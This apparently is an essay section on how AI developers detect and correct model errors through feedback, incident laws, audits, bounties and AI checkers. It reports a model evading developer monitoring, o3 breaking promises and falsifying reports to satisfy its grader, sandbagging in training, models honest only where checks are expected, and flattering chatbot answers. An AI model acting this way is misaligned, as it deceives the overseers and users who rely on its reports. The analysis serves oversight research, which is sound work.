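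*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this setting to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In this one, the agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the data center. AI debaters argue over every answer and action, a simulated human judge settles the dispute, and the company regularly retrains the model on the results. The paper must pass several more debates before anyone uses it.

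The design therefore doesn't wait for a user to notice a mistake, but it does depend on the judge. Buhl and colleagues distinguish two ways a judge can be wrong. Random errors should cancel out during training. If the judge picks the wrong side 30% of the time at random, the honest side still wins 70% of the debates, and training favors honesty. But if judges believe a particular false claim 70% of the time, training favors that claim, and more debates reinforce it.

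The errors people miss in published work look more systematic than random. Referees tend to find the same easy errors, and readers trust whatever looks normal. Feedback from users would probably have the same bias.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could yet make a strong safety case this way. For one thing, nobody knows how to make sure a model isn't holding back its best arguments during training. The approach also fails where a few errors could do great harm, because the harm would come before the retraining.

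Training on user ratings is much simpler, but it relies on users to recognize a good answer. When users give a thumbs-up to a convincing mistake, training rewards the mistake. Such ratings contributed to the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days.

### When the legal reporting clocks start

Incident reporting laws require companies to tell a government about serious failures. Two American states have passed such laws for developers of the largest AI models. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report, and New York's RAISE Act gives it 72 hours, but neither period starts when the incident happens. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

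California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, although a California State Assembly analysis describes it as running from the incident itself. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to the amended text published by the New York State Senate. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) notes that in California, by contrast, an incident must definitely have taken place. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

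Suppose a model begins to evade its developer's monitoring on 1 March. On 1 September engineers find logs that give them good reason to suspect this, and on 1 October they confirm it. If the incident qualifies under both laws, neither law counts the six months before engineers found the logs. New York's deadline is 4 September, and California's is 16 October if discovery means confirmation.

If such incidents took two years to discover, the difference between 3 and 15 days would hardly matter. The laws speed up reporting, the second step of the correction chain, but do much less to help people notice incidents. New York requires large developers to publish how they identify critical incidents, which at least lets outsiders ask whether developers are looking for them. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report.

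The laws also cover very little of what this evidence is about. For example, giving thousands of voters a wrong registration deadline would not meet New York's definition of a critical safety incident. That definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

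Members of the public can report incidents too. But the reports are exempt from both states' public records laws, and outsiders will see only anonymized annual summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later.

### A million answers a day

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, 1% of them are wrong, and people eventually catch 2% of the wrong ones, after 30 days on average. The 2% is an assumption, though it falls within the range estimated earlier for errors that need data the reader lacks. Of each day's 10,000 errors, people will catch 200 and never catch the other 9,800. Since each day's 200 go undiscovered for an average of 30 days, the number awaiting discovery at any time is

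200 × 30 = 6,000

A developer can improve these figures in different ways.

| Change | Errors never caught, per day | Errors awaiting discovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,800 | 6,000 |
| People catch errors in 15 days instead of 30 | 9,800 | 3,000 |
| People catch 10% of errors instead of 2% | 9,000 | 30,000 |
| The model makes half as many errors | 4,900 | 3,000 |

Faster discovery shortens the queue but doesn't change the 9,800. Better detection lengthens the queue because more errors will eventually be discovered. A developer who judged its oversight by the length of the queue would therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Making fewer errors helps most in this example.

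The uncaught errors also affect later training. If the developer treats every answer without a complaint as good, 9,800 of its 999,800 "good" answers are wrong. The error rate in the training data is then 0.98%, compared with 1% before anyone complained. Such feedback removes almost none of the errors unless the model learns a general lesson from the 200 that people caught.

### When it pays to admit ignorance

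Low detection rates also change what a model gains from honesty. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question and can either invent one or say so. An invented answer earns 1 point if nobody catches it and costs L points if somebody does. Admitting ignorance earns r. If people catch errors with probability p, an invented answer earns on average

(1 − p) − pL

Honesty pays only if r is larger than this, which means

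L > (1 − p − r) / p

With p = 0.02 and r = 0.5, the result is 0.48 / 0.02 = 24, so the penalty for a caught error must be more than 24 times the reward for an uncaught one.

| Share of errors caught (p) | Penalty needed when r = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 24 |
| 10% | 4 |
| 30% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0 |

The penalty must be even larger if the model sometimes guesses correctly. If half of its guesses are right and a right answer also earns 1 point, only 1% of its guesses lead to a caught error, and the threshold rises to 49.

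*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a penalty for wrong answers in tests, so that "I don't know" can be the best response. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 and "I don't know" earns 0, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident, since its expected score at 90% is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. This works in a test because every mistake can be found with the answer key. If reviewers caught only 2% of mistakes and scored the rest as correct, an answer certain to be wrong would still earn an average of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.80 points.

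A developer can't simply set a huge penalty either, because users sometimes complain about correct answers. If they complained about 2% of the correct answers on some unwelcome subject, a penalty of 24 would reduce the average reward for a correct answer to 0.5, no more than the reward for admitting ignorance. The model would then gain nothing by giving people true answers they dislike.

Real training differs from this calculation in several ways. Training makes responses that scored well more likely, whether or not the model works out the odds. Models also make many mistakes without any sign that they are wrong, so they never face a choice between inventing an answer and admitting they don't have one. Before release, developers do much of their training on problems with known answers, where p is close to 1.

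The most hopeful difference is that a model may be unable to predict which errors people will catch. Penalizing the errors they do catch could then discourage similar errors that nobody would have noticed. This protection disappears if the model learns to recognize the situations in which someone checks.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for responses that score well, in this case with an automated grader. The researchers asked whether this teaches a model to do what its developer intends or what it expects the grader to reward. The two usually look the same because graders mostly reward the intended behavior.

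The researchers separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos, news articles and research papers. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same coding task. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then keep the promise or break it to finish the job.

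They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during a single training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the gap came mainly from the model becoming honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In a second task, where the model could falsify a report, the gap was also small for the early version and large for the late one.

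The pattern extended to choices with no moral content. Højmark and colleagues set the grader's coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, against those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Averaged over 14 tests, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

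These results suggest that p in the formula should be the chance of detection that the model has learned to expect, which may vary by situation. A model that is honest only where it expects a check will look good in audits it recognizes and worse elsewhere. But Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the chance of being caught, so they haven't tested the formula.

They also acknowledge that the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. o3's training may have been unusual, or the documents may not have worked as well on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get a reliable method, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. *Physics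 of RL* offers another possible explanation, a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

The late version of o3 had no safety training, so we can't conclude that released models generally behave like it. But a developer that trains a model on feedback from use shouldn't assume that the model will apply what it learned where there is no feedback.

### Reports that arrive after the model has gone

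Suppose people are equally likely to report an error in any week, however long it has already gone unnoticed, and that half of all eventual reports arrive within two years. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution. The share of reports that arrive within 13 weeks is

1 − 0.5^(13/104) ≈ 0.083

or about 8%. The developer would receive the other 92% later.

The exponential curve fits the retraction record well. With Joëts and Mignon's median of 640 days, it predicts that 27% of retractions come within 285 days and 78% within 1,387 days. The actual figures were 25% and 75%. Using that median instead of two years would raise the 13-week share only to about 9%.

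Thirteen weeks is a high estimate of how long a model stays current. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Sol in October 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Sol in November. If a model is replaced after five weeks, only about 3% of the eventual error reports will have come in by then. A personal note on Christiano's setting, *low vs high stakes alignment*, assumes a retraining delay, k, of one to three months. But a developer can't train on an error that nobody has reported, so k has to include the time until discovery. If the typical delay is two years instead of three months, Christiano's bound on the loss is eight times as large.

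The number of errors awaiting discovery would also rise, from 6,000 to about 210,000, because an exponential distribution with a two-year median has an average delay of nearly three years.

Late reports can still help, because a new model may share its predecessor's fault, especially if the developer trained both on similar data. The developer can also turn an old report into a test for every later model. But it has lost the chance to protect the people who used the old model, and it can't be sure that the new model's faults resemble the reported ones.

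Visible chatbot faults like GPT-4o's flattery are probably caught far sooner than the two-year median delay. The long delays in science are a better guide to errors that look normal, such as a plausible but wrong statistic in a business report. A developer that looked only at errors reported quickly would underestimate the delay for the rest, because of the right truncation described earlier.

### The best case for relying on feedback

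The strongest argument for learning from deployment is that a developer needs to hear about only one example of each kind of error, and a popular model repeats its faults many times. If people have an independent 2% chance of catching each error, their chance of catching at least one example of a fault rises quickly with the number of examples.

| How often the fault occurs | Examples in 13 weeks | Chance of at least one catch |
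|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 13 | 23% |
| Once a day | 91 | 84% |
| Ten times a day | 910 | Over 99.9% |

Most of the 9,800 uncaught errors a day might then be repeats of faults the developer has already heard about and can fix. A commenter on Christiano's post goes further and argues that existing techniques are good enough to "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment.

This argument is much stronger than the raw detection rates suggest, but it doesn't work for faults that users can't see. If nobody who receives a summary can know that a file was missing, the chance of a report is zero, even across a thousand copies. The 2% could come from people catching 20% of one tenth of the faults and none of the rest. The table would then understate the chance of a report for the visible faults and overstate it for the others.

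Someone also has to diagnose the fault from the reports. A single complaint about a fault that occurs once a day looks like any other complaint. Anthropic had a stream of complaints and still needed weeks to identify three bugs. Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad fix, for example if training teaches the model to phrase a wrong answer in a way that draws fewer complaints.

Developers could test the best case by auditing a random sample of answers, sorting the errors into kinds, and searching their records for earlier complaints about each kind. If users had already described 45 of 50 kinds, feedback would be doing most of what its supporters hope, whereas only five would mean the developer had been correcting the visible faults and missing the others. No company seems to have published such a comparison.

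Until one does, developers can reasonably rely on feedback for common faults that users can recognize and that do little harm before they are fixed. For other faults, they need someone or something to look for errors without waiting for complaints.

### Random audits and planted errors

Suppose 0.1% of answers contain a serious error and reviewers read 10,000 answers chosen at random. The sample should include about ten errors. If reviewers recognize 30% of the errors they read, about what referees achieved in the *BMJ* trials, they will find three on average. The chance that they find at least one is

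1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.3)^10,000 ≈ 0.95

So even mediocre reviewers are very likely to discover that the problem exists. At ten minutes per answer, the audit would take about 1,670 hours, most of a year's work for one person, which a large developer could staff.

User reports could find more errors without the work an audit takes. At a million answers a day, users who caught 2% of these errors would find 20 a day. But the audit samples answers at random, so it can estimate how many errors there are and can include kinds that users never report. Three finds are too few for a precise estimate, though. After allowing for recall, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.02% to 0.3%.

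Audits are poorly suited to very rare errors. Reviewers would need to read about ten million answers to have the same 95% chance of finding an error that occurs once in a million. Privacy also limits audits, because a developer that audits only the conversations users agree to share no longer has a random sample.

The developer can estimate what share of errors reviewers catch by planting some. Suppose it mixes 100 answers with known errors into the 10,000. If reviewers catch 30, their recall is about 30%, with a plausible range from 22% to 40%. Recall matters most when the audit finds no errors beyond the planted ones. That result would suggest an error rate below about 0.03% if the reviewers were perfect, but only below 0.1% if they catch 30% of errors.

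The planted answers go only to reviewers, not users, which avoids the ethical problem of the Wikipedia experiments. They take little of the reviewers' time, but experts have to write them. They are also limited by how realistic their mistakes are. A developer could reuse mistakes from real conversations, but it knows only about the ones somebody noticed, and reviewers would probably catch those more often than mistakes nobody has noticed.

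### Paying people to find errors

Software companies have long paid bug bounties to outsiders who find security flaws. ERROR, a program at the University of Bern, applies the idea to published science. According to Horizons' *Mistakes for sale*, the psychologist Malte Elson and Ruben Arslan of the University of Leipzig launched it in February 2024 with a budget of 250,000 Swiss francs. In Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, Elson explains why it is needed with his standard example, the Reinhart and Rogoff paper.

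Authors receive 250 francs for submitting a paper. Reviewers earn up to 1,000 francs for each paper they check, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for errors, depending on their seriousness (Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science*). Horizons gives the top reward as 2,000 francs.

This addresses two of the reasons errors survive. Reviewers have a motive to read closely, and authors who agree to take part are less likely to fight the result. In The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, two early participants, Russell Poldrack and Jan Wessel, discuss why their field should attach less shame to mistakes. Elson was still presenting the program in April 2026, according to *Global metascience seminar monitor* (2026).

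However, at 1,250 francs per paper for the reviewer and the author, the starting budget would pay for only 200 papers, before any bonuses or staff costs. Journals publish millions of papers a year, and chatbots give far more answers. Paid checking at this price makes sense only for influential work, or for finding kinds of fault that affect many answers at once.

If an AI developer pays only for confirmed errors, people will look where errors are easy to find and submit doubtful ones. Digital Science's *The TL;DR on… ERROR* raises a similar concern about people who put profit before science. ERROR reduces this problem by paying reviewers a fee for checking, so they earn something even if they find nothing. With either kind of payment, the developer can estimate an error rate only if it chooses the answers to be checked at random.

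### AI checkers and shared blind spots

Only software can check every answer. The GPT-5 checker for AI papers found 60% of planted mistakes. Users catch 200 of the chatbot's 10,000 daily errors. A checker that did as well on those errors as the GPT-5 checker did on papers would catch 6,000, far more than any other remedy discussed here.

False alarms limit how people can use the checker. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 990,000 correct answers, it would raise 9,900 false alarms a day in addition to the 6,000 real errors it catches. Reviewing all 15,900 flags at ten minutes each would take about 330 people working full-time. A developer would more likely have the chatbot reconsider flagged answers automatically and have people review a sample.

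Adding a second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two checkers each miss 40% of errors independently, they both miss 16%. But suppose every available model misses the same 30% of errors, for example because the models learned the same misconception from the same texts. Two checkers that each miss 40% overall would then miss 31% together, and ten would still miss 30%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the same point about methods that compare several answers from a model, which can miss consistent systematic errors.

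Agreement between checkers therefore doesn't prove that an answer is right. Developers can reduce the overlap in checkers' errors by using models from other companies, or checks that don't rely on a language model's judgment, such as looking up a reference or comparing an agent's report with its log of opened files. Human audits of answers that every checker approved would show how many errors remain.

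A checker also becomes less trustworthy once the developer trains the model to satisfy it. The results from o3 suggest that a model can learn to satisfy the grader rather than follow the developer's intentions, and a checker used in training is a grader. A drop in alarms could then mean fewer errors or better-hidden ones. The developer should keep at least one checker and some of the human audits out of training as an independent measure, although this means giving up feedback that might have improved the model.

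### Holding back actions that people can't undo

Feedback comes too late for some errors, however good it is. An agent may delete the only copy of a file, send a payment or publish private information. The developer can make the agent ask a person before such an action, or block the action entirely.

If 1% of an agent system's million daily actions were irreversible, people would have to confirm 10,000 a day. At two minutes each, that would take about 40 people working full-time, and customers would lose some of the speed they are paying for. People may also start confirming actions out of habit, which would make them as unreliable a safeguard as the doctors who sent faulty AI drafts unedited.

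A waiting period is cheaper. The system could keep deleted files for 30 days or hold large payments overnight. But the extra time helps little unless someone uses it to check for errors. If errors came to light as slowly as in the two-year example, only about 3% of the reports would arrive in the first 30 days. A company that keeps deleted files for 30 days should assign someone to review a sample of them before that time ends.

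It can also be hard to tell in advance which actions are irreversible. A patient who took the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice can ask again but can't undo the dose, and a voter who relied on a wrong deadline can't register once the real one has passed. In both cases the chatbot only answered a question, so a rule about which actions the software may take wouldn't stop it.

Christiano's "thousand tiny pieces" are harder still. Suppose a bank's AI system slightly underrates applicants from one district. Each refusal is small, and the bank could reverse any of them on appeal. After five years, businesses have closed and families have moved away, though no single decision would have seemed important enough to hold back. The bank could detect the pattern by regularly comparing its refusals with the repayment records of similar borrowers elsewhere, but only if someone thought to do so.
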